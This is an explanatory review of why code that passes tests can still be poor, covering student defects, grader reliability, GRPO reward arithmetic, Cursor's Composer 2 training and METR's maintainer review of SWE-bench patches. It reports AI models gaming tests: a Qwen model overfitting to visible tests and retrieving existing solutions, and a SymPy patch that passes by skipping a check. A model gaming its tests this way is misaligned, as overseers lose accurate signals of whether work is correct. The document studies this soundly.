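Students may leave a defect in working code because they don't recognise it, or because they recognise it but see no reason to fix it. An explanation can help students who don't recognise the defect, but those who see no reason to fix it may already know the explanation and need an incentive, such as a grade.

Silva and colleagues tried to separate the two by talking to 20 Campinas students about defects in their own code. Many had misunderstood how loops or conditionals work. Some thought they had to update a `for` loop's counter themselves, so they overwrote it inside the loop. Some believed they had to recheck a `while` loop's condition at the end of each iteration. Others didn't understand that an `elif` runs only when the earlier conditions have failed, or thought that an `else` was compulsory.

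Other students knew what they were doing but cared mainly about passing the tests. They used single letters as names because these were quicker to type, and didn't spend time organising their code. Some copied and pasted `elif` lines without considering whether the last one should be an `else`. Effenberger and Pelánek suspect the same attitude among students on the Czech site, who often want to finish their homework quickly.

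A few students said they had added unnecessary checks on purpose, repeating conditions that the program had already tested, because they wanted to be sure of passing. The test-based grade seems to have encouraged this defect rather than just failed to discourage it. This is the only direct evidence in these studies that concern about tests adds defects, and it is limited because it relies on what a few students said about their own motives.

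A student may recheck a condition out of caution or because they don't understand `elif`, so counting these defects can't show how many students had each reason. The starter-code experiment is more informative. It offered no grade for quality, so the students who changed their approach probably hadn't known or thought of the shorter version. The 40% who continued as before may not have understood the purpose of the starter code, or may have ignored it.

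Students who are no longer complete beginners may also write bad code without knowing it. In *Automated Style Feedback for Advanced Beginner Java Programmers*, Blau (2015) built a feedback tool for students in their second or third Java course and described them as able to write a working program but lacking "the judgment to recognize bad code when they see it".

Teachers contribute to some defects too. When a Campinas assignment gave its inputs uninformative names, students copied them and invented similar names for their other variables. One instructor's slides reused the names of built-in functions. Some students did the same in their code, although none of them mentioned the slides as the reason. The instructor had overlooked the problem and corrected the slides for the following term.

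### Are analyser warnings real defects?

These counts may overstate how many defects student code has, because they include violations of some rules that matter little in a beginner's exercise, such as the one about `final`.

One way to test this objection is to ask teachers. Silva and colleagues showed 32 instructors from seven countries a description and a code sample for each of the 45 misconceptions, and asked whether it was severe, meaning that a course should give high priority to explaining it. Here are some of the answers:

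| Misconception | Severe | Neutral or blank | Not severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the counter of a `for` loop | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Functions or variables with uninformative names | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Rechecking a condition in an `elif` or `else` | 23 | 4 | 5 |
| Writing special cases for the visible tests | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Unexplained numbers in calculations | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Unused variable | 13 | 9 | 10 |
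| Redundant or simplifiable true-or-false comparison | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Unused import | 5 | 8 | 19 |

A majority of the 32 instructors called 29 of the 45 misconceptions severe, so they saw real problems in code that passes its tests. But most did not consider unused variables or unused imports severe, although these were the two most frequent Java issues on JetBrains Academy. Overwriting a loop counter, which 31 of the instructors called severe, appeared in only 1.8% of correct submissions at Campinas.

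These ratings measure teaching priority, which is not quite the same as harm to maintainability. An instructor might rate an unused import low because a student can delete it in a second, but still want it deleted. Overwriting a loop counter, however, shows a misunderstanding that will probably cause wrong results in some later program.

Some warnings are also associated with incorrect code, so they are more than noise. Edwards and colleagues found a strong correlation between coding flaws and program correctness, even when students eventually fixed the flaws, and Liu, Calver and Craig found a correlation in Python too. Senger, Edwards and Ellis, in *Helping Student Programmers Through Industrial-Strength Static Analysis*, describe similar earlier results for FindBugs, an analyser for professional Java programmers. But the correlation may arise because struggling students make both kinds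 of mistake, and it is little evidence of whether a working program will be hard to change.

People grade program quality very inconsistently, so their grades are not a reliable substitute for the analyser's results. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer and colleagues divided 28 graders into seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 Java programs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.667 before they draw tentative conclusions. The average alpha was 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation.

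Individual graders were also inconsistent. One program appeared twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

Graders also make mistakes on simple matters, so differences in taste can't explain all of this. In *Human vs. Automated Coding Style Grading in Computing Education*, Perretta, Weimer and DeOrio (2019) studied 621 submissions to a C++ project at the University of Michigan. Fifteen paid student graders scored the submissions for style, each grading a different set. Ten graders gave similar scores, and the other five differed significantly from them. Most of the differences were small. Fourteen graders averaged between 19 and 21 points out of 22, and the other averaged 17.

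The graders looked less reliable when their scores were compared with the analysers' output. Line length is easy to check, and the rubric set a soft limit of 80 characters. The analyser reported only lines over 90 characters, yet about 27% of the submissions with full marks for line length had ten or more such lines, and about 23% of those with zero marks had none. One student received full marks for dividing the code into helper functions despite having 746 duplicated lines. Perretta and colleagues had planned to judge the analysers against the human scores, but concluded that the scores were too inconsistent.

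So neither analysers nor human graders give a reliable overall score for quality. An analyser applies its rules consistently, but the rules may be trivial, while a person can judge what matters but may overlook it or judge it differently the next day. Asking people about specific defects seems to work better than asking them to grade whole programs. Almost all the instructors agreed about the overwritten loop counter, though they saw it in a short sample with an explanation, which is much easier than finding it in a student's homework.

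The objection is partly right, because many of the most common warnings are about things that few teachers consider serious. A headline rate such as 52.7% therefore makes correct student code sound worse than it is. Code that gets full marks from an autograder does contain defects that nearly all teachers object to, but the ones that researchers can detect reliably usually appear in only a few percent of programs.

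## How a pass-or-fail reward acts on code quality: the case of Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, explained how it had trained its coding model Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a method close to GRPO, but without some terms of the formula. Cursor removed one of them because it can turn tiny differences between equally correct solutions into large changes to the model. A worked example shows how this happens, and how a reward that records only passes and failures can change a model's coding style.

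### Three groups of eight solutions

When a model has written a group of solutions to one task, GRPO turns each solution's reward into an advantage, a number that says how strongly training makes that solution more or less likely. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, give the usual formula, which in words is:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
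```

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. A solution's advantage is positive if its reward is above the mean and negative if it is below.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the museum ticket task, four clean and four messy. The reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Here are three possible outcomes:

| Group | Clean code that passes | Messy code that passes | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Total for clean code | Total for messy code |
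|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.03 | +1.03 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | (no failures) | 0 | 0 |

In group A, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a pass gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a failure gets −1. Each style has two passes and two failures, which cancel out. Training makes the passing solutions more likely, but it doesn't favour either style.

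In group B, five of the eight solutions pass, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The messy solutions have three passes and one failure, so their advantages add up to 3 × 0.775 − 1.291, or about 1.03. The clean solutions' advantages add up to about −1.03. Training therefore pushes the model towards messy code, even though the reward doesn't depend on style.

In group C, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if four of the solutions are much easier to maintain than the others.

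These totals simplify what training does. The real update changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), and solutions with similar code affect each other. But the totals do show which way the reward pushes. For any mix of clean and messy solutions, the total for the messy ones is:

```
(number clean × number messy / group size)
    × (messy pass rate − clean pass rate) / standard deviation
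```

The reward's effect on style therefore depends on the gap between the two pass rates. The effect is also zero when all the solutions have the same style, because there are no differences in style to compare.

In any one group, the extra messy pass may be luck. If clean and messy code are equally likely to pass, the effects of luck will mostly cancel out over many groups. A systematic difference in pass rates would add up, and because the run by Li and colleagues contained 49,152 groups, even a small difference could have a noticeable effect.

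Unnecessary checks might cause such a difference, because they rarely make a program fail and one may turn out to be needed. Duplicated code might have the opposite effect if the model fixes a mistake in one copy but not the other.

There is little data on how bad habits relate to passing, but *The Verification Horizon* reports some for habits worse than untidiness. A Qwen model fitted its code too closely to the visible tests in 30% of its attempts, and 51.6% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 60.0% of attempts overall. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those succeeded. A test-only reward might therefore discourage overfitting to tests and encourage looking up answers, but these overall rates don't settle the question, because GRPO compares only solutions to the same task and the model may have overfitted mainly on hard tasks.

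GRPO also gives every token in a solution the same advantage. If a passing solution contains an unused variable, training reinforces the line that declares it along with the lines that made the program work. This effect is weaker if the model also writes passing solutions without the variable.

### How a tiny bonus becomes a large one

Now suppose that all eight solutions pass, as in group C, but the developers add a bonus of 0.02 for clean code. The clean solutions get 1.02 and the messy ones 1.00. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are:

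```
clean:  (1.02 − 1.01) / 0.01 = +1
messy:  (1.00 − 1.01) / 0.01 = −1
```

These advantages equal those of a pass and a failure in group A, although the bonus is only a fiftieth of the reward for passing. A bonus of 0.0002 would have the same effect under this formula.

Dividing by the standard deviation inflates any small difference in reward, whether it comes from cleaner code, a measurement error or a slight preference for some irrelevant habit. Cursor therefore leaves out the division, explaining in its report that in a group where every attempt is equally correct, "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted". Without the division, the clean and messy solutions in the example get +0.01 and −0.01, while a pass and a failure in group A get +0.5 and −0.5, so the bonus again counts for a fiftieth as much as passing.

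*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar problem with GRPO and a different remedy. Rounding the reward removed very small differences, and correctness became much more stable during training. In the example above, rounding to one decimal place would remove the bonus.

The division also changes how much each task counts. If seven of eight solutions pass, the single failure gets an advantage of −2.65 with the division and −0.88 without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that nearly unanimous groups can have too much influence for this reason.

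Dropping the division doesn't remove the push towards messy code in group B. A pass there would get +0.375 and a failure −0.625, so the messy solutions would still total +0.5. Cursor's change limits the effect of small differences in reward, but it can't correct for tests that messy code passes more often than clean code.

### What Cursor saw in training

Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on software tasks. The model worked in copies of the Cursor editor, where it could read and edit files, search the project and run commands in a terminal.

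During reinforcement learning, Cursor noticed that the model had started to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. In the ticket function, this might look something like the following (an invented example):

```python
# Members pay 5 less. Does that include children? The task
# doesn't exclude them, so probably yes. Wait, what about
# someone who is exactly 18? They pay the adult price, so
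# the discount still works. Let me just subtract it here.
if is_member:
    price -= 5
```

The code works, and comments don't affect the tests, but anyone who later changes the discount has to read the model's deliberations in them to check for anything important. Cursor also saw that the model came to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. That is a flaw in how the model works, but it doesn't necessarily make the finished code worse.

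The comments are an example of a reward adding defects, one of its three possible effects, because the model began to write them during training. Cursor doesn't say how common they were or why they appeared. One possible explanation is that writing out its reasoning helped the model reach a correct solution, and that the reward didn't discourage it from doing so in comments.

However, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Composer 2's reward depended on succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles as well as correctness. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalised poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It sometimes added further rewards when it saw new kinds of bad behaviour. The report doesn't specify which rewards were active when the comments appeared, so the comments can't be attributed to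 the tests alone.

One part of the reward penalises effort. Cursor adds up the tokens the model uses for thinking, calling tools, reading their output and writing its final message, along with the number of tool calls and turns, giving each a weight. If the total is *x*, the penalty is:

```
((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))
```

The constants *k* and *q* determine how the penalty curves. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, for example, the penalty simplifies to *x* / (1 + *x*). Raising *x* from 1 to 2 then adds about 0.17 to the penalty, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds less than 0.01. Cursor wanted to make the model quick on easy tasks without discouraging long work on hard ones.

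The model presumably edits files through its tools, so long comments should increase this penalty. But if thinking tokens had a higher weight than tool tokens, the model could have reduced the penalty by moving its reasoning into comments. Cursor doesn't give the weights, so this is only a guess.

It's also hard to tell how well the added style rewards worked. Cursor has an internal evaluation of the quality of code and comments, but the main results in its report cover accuracy, token use and cost.

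### Habits, drift and length

Even when the reward doesn't score style, a model's style depends on more than whether clean code passes more often.

#### Habits from pretraining

Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and code, and it learns bad coding practices from that code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that ran pylint on three training datasets and on model-generated code. The most common code smells in the datasets were also the most common in the generated code. The experiment did not test this relationship statistically, so it is weak evidence that the smells in the training data caused those in the generated code.

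In a second experiment described there, models translated programs between languages. The translations had smells that seemed typical of what the models had learned about the new language, rather than smells carried over from the original program.

These habits limit GRPO because it can only compare solutions that the model writes. If a model almost always gives functions vague names, a group of eight solutions will rarely include one with good names. A test-only reward then has little effect on naming in either direction.

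#### The penalty for drifting

Many training recipes subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. They usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If tests favour neither style, the penalty helps keep the rate of defects near its starting level.

The penalty is often small. Suppose training raises the share of clean code a model writes from 50% to 90%. If we treat style as a single choice, the divergence from the starting model is about 0.37. Robeyns and Aitchison multiply the divergence by 0.001, which gives a penalty of less than 0.0004, and that would hardly offset a consistent incentive from the tests.

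According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") removes the penalty for drifting, the division by the standard deviation, and an adjustment for length. Cursor also removed the division and the length adjustment but kept a penalty for drifting.

#### Length bias

The adjustment for length affects how wordy the model becomes. Standard GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its number of tokens. Here is what that does to solutions of 100 and 400 tokens with advantages of +1 and −1:

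| | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passing solution, push per token | +0.01 | +0.0025 |
| Failing solution, push per token | −0.01 | −0.0025 |

Training reinforces the tokens of passing solutions more strongly when the solution is short, and discourages the tokens of failing solutions less when the solution is long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that this bias may partly explain why answers grow longer during training.

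*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the bias favours shorter answers when the model is usually right and longer ones when it is usually wrong. The paper describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, where the positive and negative contributions roughly balance, and larger in a related method called GSPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when a small Qwen model was trained with GRPO. This fits the theory, though a model may also write more when a problem is hard.

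So if length bias has any effect on code that passes its tests, it should favour shorter answers. But an answer often includes a long chain of reasoning before the code, and the division by length counts the reasoning as well as the code. Kadam found no study that directly measured whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code. Short code isn't always clean either. One comparison that Kadam cites found that models tended to write shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions.

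### Quality before and after training on tests

We can't tell from the arithmetic how often messy code passes in practice. Two studies compare a model's code before and after training in which the reward came only from tests, although this comparison wasn't the main aim of either study.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly tested a reward that included code quality. As a control, they trained copies of their models with a reward based only on unit tests, which was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for code that didn't run. They used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained them with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that doesn't compare solutions within a group.

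They tested the models on 519 algorithmic problems and measured maintainability with MyPy, a static type checker for Python. MyPy reports, for example, a function that doesn't declare what type of value it returns, or code that divides text by a number. A program counted as maintainable only if MyPy found no issues.

| | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests, before | 19.7% | 49.9% | 59.0% |
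| Passed all tests, after | 25.0% | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| No MyPy issues, before | 21.8% | 14.1% | 15.8% |
| No MyPy issues, after | 17.3% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| No MyPy issues among passing programs, before | 25.5% | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| No MyPy issues among passing programs, after | 30.0% | 20.3% | 18.2% |

Correctness rose at every size, while maintainability hardly changed in the two larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model produced three more programs without issues than before, and the 7-billion-parameter model produced four fewer. The smallest model produced 23 fewer, which looks like a real decline.

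The last two rows, calculated from the published rates, suggest otherwise. Among programs that passed the tests, the smallest model's share without issues rose from 26 of 102 before training to 39 of 130 after, so its overall decline came entirely from programs that failed. These numbers are small, and the trained models also passed problems that they had failed before. But the table gives no sign that test-only training made working code less maintainable by this measure, which fits the assumption that tests leave quality defects roughly as they were.

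However, the models' code could have become considerably worse without these percentages changing much. MyPy does not detect vague names, duplicated code or comments full of reasoning. The percentages also count a program with one issue the same as a program with ten, and most programs already had at least one issue before training.

Security changed far more in the same experiment. Yao and colleagues also trained models to write database queries and checked the code for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a query. These two lines both find rooms below a maximum price:

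```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < {max_price}")
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < ?", (max_price,))
```

The top line pastes the user's input into the query, so an attacker could enter a command in place of a price. The bottom line passes the input separately, which prevents this. With an ordinary price, both return the same rooms and pass the same tests.

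Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote code with no detected flaw in 75 of 85 tasks. After training with tests as the only reward, it did so in 5 of 85, while the share of tasks where its code passed the tests rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. For the two smaller models, the share of tasks with no detected flaw fell from about half to less than one in ten. On a separate benchmark covering many kinds of security flaws, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%.

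SQL injection is a security flaw, so these figures don't measure maintainability. But they show that test-only training can greatly change a property that the tests never check. Pasting values into the query may have been an easier way to get a working program. If so, the unsafe solutions may have passed more often than the safe ones, as the messy solutions did in group B.

*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026), which trains a model to use unfamiliar software libraries, reports a change in the opposite direction. The base model, Qwen3-32B, correctly completed function names from the 12 chosen libraries 10.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for NumPy, a very popular library. For comparison with the paper's method, Kadam trained a copy of the model with ordinary GRPO and a reward based only on running the code. The reward rose in steps from 0 for code that Python couldn't parse to 1 for code that passed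 automatically generated tests.

| | Before training | After ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved per attempt | 28.5% | 52.7% |
| Average length of a passing solution | 94.6 tokens | 71.3 tokens |
| Average calls to the library in a passing solution | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Share of code that follows the library's typical patterns | 18% | 41% |

The passing solutions became about a quarter shorter and used 37% fewer library calls, although the reward didn't measure length or library calls. The trained model also solved many more tasks, and the newly solved ones were probably harder than average, so the reduction on any given task may be larger than these figures.

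Test rewards seem to have removed quality defects here. The most likely reason is that the model learned the libraries. A programmer who doesn't know that a library has a suitable function will write a longer workaround and make more mistakes. Clean code would then pass more often, and training would favour it. Length bias may also have shortened the passing solutions. The same improvement seems less likely on tasks like the ticket function, which require nothing the model hasn't already learned. Kadam also didn't measure names, comments or how easily people could change the code.

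Neither study tracked a wide range of quality defects through a long training run. Researchers could do this without training a new model, because checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code from a GRPO run on code are public. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used them to measure the model's recall of information from its prompt, which fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. Running several linters on code generated by these checkpoints would show whether unused variables, duplicated code and long comments became more or less common as the model learned to pass tests.

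## Maintainers review patches that passed their tests

Linters can count defects in a model's code, but they can't show whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it, would accept the code. In March 2026 the research organisation METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed code written by AI models. They accepted about four in ten of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten changes written by people.

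### How the review worked

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in 12 Python projects. For each task, a model reads the report and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the project's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs tests the model can't see. Some are like the tests in the Qwen Team's training tasks, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked before. Passing a task therefore closely resembles earning the full reward in training that rewards only passing tests.

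METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one of pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests reject good patches.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They also gave the main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write proper ones.

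METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, whereas reviewers normally judge the contributor as well as the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. The effort respondents would put into a review depended on whether someone explained the change, answered questions and took responsibility for it afterwards, but they didn't reject changes just because AI had written them. Without names, the maintainers in METR's study had to rely mostly on the code, though they may still have guessed some authors from the style or recognised a human patch that was already part of their project.

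### The human baseline

METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written for the same tasks and that the projects had merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though on average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Like the graders of student code, the maintainers evidently didn't all apply one fixed standard.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

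```
adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68
```

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted ones. Together, these two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

| | Share of tasks |
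|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainer accepted the patch | 23% |
| Accepted, after the adjustment | 34% |

The maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR's summary says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of them, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at 54% and about 29 points at 80%, so it is sizeable either way.

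Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept one bad patch in ten, then about 51% of the patches that passed the tests deserved to be merged, not the 58% that the adjustment implies.

Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, argued in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good style is largely a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The human baseline partly accounts for this, since the same maintainers also judged the human code. When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the raw gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About a third of the raw gap therefore seems to come from patches that were nearly good enough, and the rest from patches with larger problems.

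The maintainers' individual standards may still have affected the size of the gap. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest figure comes from one maintainer and only 19 problems, according to the programmer Simon Willison's count of the benchmark's tasks.

### Weak tests and quality defects

A maintainer may reject a patch that passed because the tests missed a mistake, or because the code works but is badly written. The museum ticket function shows the difference. Its five tests use the ages 17, 18 and 30, so a version that wrongly charged four-year-olds the adult price would pass them all. One more test would catch the mistake:

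```python
assert ticket_price(4, False) == 10
```

Developers can strengthen a weak test suite by adding tests, but tests that check the price would never catch the unused variable `temp` in the messy version.

METR asked the maintainers to choose between three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's standards.
- **Broken other code:** the patch damages something else in the project.
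- **Failed core function:** the patch doesn't properly solve the reported problem, or has bugs.

Only the first is purely about quality defects. The other two mean that the patch does something wrong and the tests didn't notice.

METR shows the share of each reason only in a chart. All three reasons occurred, and some rejections had no recorded reason. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to failures of core function. Rejections for breaking other code were rare, as Ritter pointed out. The headline gap therefore includes functional failures as well as bad style. But the quality category misses some badly written code, because a patch that doesn't work and is hard to read counts only under its main problem.

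In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how often the benchmark's tests miss mistakes. They studied patches by three AI tools on all 500 tasks. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests failed.

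The researchers then used a language model to write tests that would pass on the human patch and fail on the AI patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing AI patches behaved differently from the human patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches and found 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

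One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The human developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the AI's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The AI's patch removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let SymPy accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

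If 11% of METR's passing patches were also incorrect, such mistakes would explain only a minority of the rejections. But the two studies used different AI tools and mostly different projects. Wang and colleagues also counted a patch as incorrect only when they were sure, whereas a maintainer can reject a patch over a suspected bug.

### Differences between models

All five models attempted the same 95 tasks, although about 2% of the patches were corrupted and METR left them out.

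| Model | Patches that passed the tests | How the results changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 30 | (earliest model) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more rejected for failed core function |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | Hardly more accepted than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer failed the tests and more were rejected only for quality |
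| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Claude 4 Opus |

Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Much of the improvement consisted of broken patches becoming working patches that the maintainers still wouldn't merge. This would be expected if a model became better at passing tests without learning to write cleaner code. But the additional tasks were probably harder than those the older model could already solve, and clean solutions to hard tasks may be rarer regardless of how a model is trained.

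GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, but the quality of their code differed considerably. A model's test score therefore doesn't determine the quality of its code. Comparing Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4.5 Sonnet also suggests that quality can improve while the test score barely changes.

Whether the gap is growing is much less certain, and METR calls the evidence on the trend weak. After the adjustment, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap seemed to shrink.

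Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* predicts each model's acceptance rate from the other models' rates, and finds that a flat line has a smaller error than a rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129). It concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five data points can't support that conclusion, because a flat line often predicts well when there is little data, even if the true trend is upwards.

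METR also converted the scores into a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. The exact numbers are unreliable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate.

### Limits of the review

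The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor whose patch is too wordy usually gets a comment and submits a shorter version. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and thinks that better instructions could probably solve many of the quality problems.

The maintainers also lacked the linters and tests that normally run automatically on a new patch. These tools usually report simple violations before a maintainer looks at the code, so some of the quality rejections may be for problems that a contributor would have fixed in a minute. The tasks were also old and came from a single benchmark, and the models were run with a single setup.

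METR's decision to count every patch that failed the tests as rejected could exaggerate the gap. OpenAI audited 138 benchmark tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

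In METR's own check, maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, from 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this hardly changed the results, which suggests the effect is small. These patches weren't a random sample, but the two findings are compatible, because a test can reject some correct solutions even if most of the patches that actually fail it are wrong.

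OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce human fixes or other details from some tasks, so these must have been in their training data. METR tested other models, which may have had the same advantage. A model that has memorised the human fix will probably write something close to what the maintainers once accepted, so memorisation would tend to make the gap look smaller.

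A maintainer's approval is only a proxy for quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes in which AI agents tried to tidy existing code. Developers merged 73.5% of them, and many of the merged changes introduced new pylint issues, often while removing others. This acceptance rate is far higher than METR's, but the tasks were of a different kind, and these were real contributions that their authors could revise before the merge.

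*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. Some of those fixes presumably corrected wrong behaviour, so the figure doesn't isolate quality defects, but it shows that problems remain after maintainers approve code.

The newest model in METR's study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is from September 2025. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, where the study appeared, had no repeat with newer models. FrontierCode, a benchmark Cognition released in June 2026, also assesses whether a maintainer would merge a patch, and it covers later models.

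### Four passing patches from an earlier study

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 was smaller than the later study, but it recorded every kind of problem in a patch rather than only the main one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. It passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers, who weren't maintainers of these projects, then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge.

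Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Their problems were:

| Problem | Patches, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 |
| Linting, formatting or type issues | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 2 |
| Core function missing or incorrect | 1 |

The linting problems occurred even though METR had told the model to run the project's linting steps. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four patches acceptable, while people had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

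One of the four was a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. It passed 26 thorough tests. But the model had written its own code to find the boundaries between characters, although the library already had a function for counting them, and had added input checks that the project didn't need. The duplicated boundary code is the same kind of defect as the repeated discount in the messy ticket function, but it is harder to spot because a reader has to know the rest of the library.

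The other 11 patches, which failed the tests, had quality problems at similar rates. Seven of the 11 were wordy, fragile or otherwise poorly written, compared with two of the four that passed. Four passing patches are far too few to tell whether clean code is much more likely to pass.

### Why the reviews can't identify the cause

A reward based on the tests would have given all 265 passing patches full marks, but the maintainers rejected most of them. The review therefore shows how much such a reward misses, though it doesn't show that training on tests caused the defects.

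Every model in these studies was a finished commercial product whose training combined many signals. Besides test results, these may include human-written code, people's preferences between answers, and direct rewards for style. GPT-5's weaker code quality could come from heavier training on tests, a smaller reward for style, different pretraining data, or a poor fit with the setup that ran the models.

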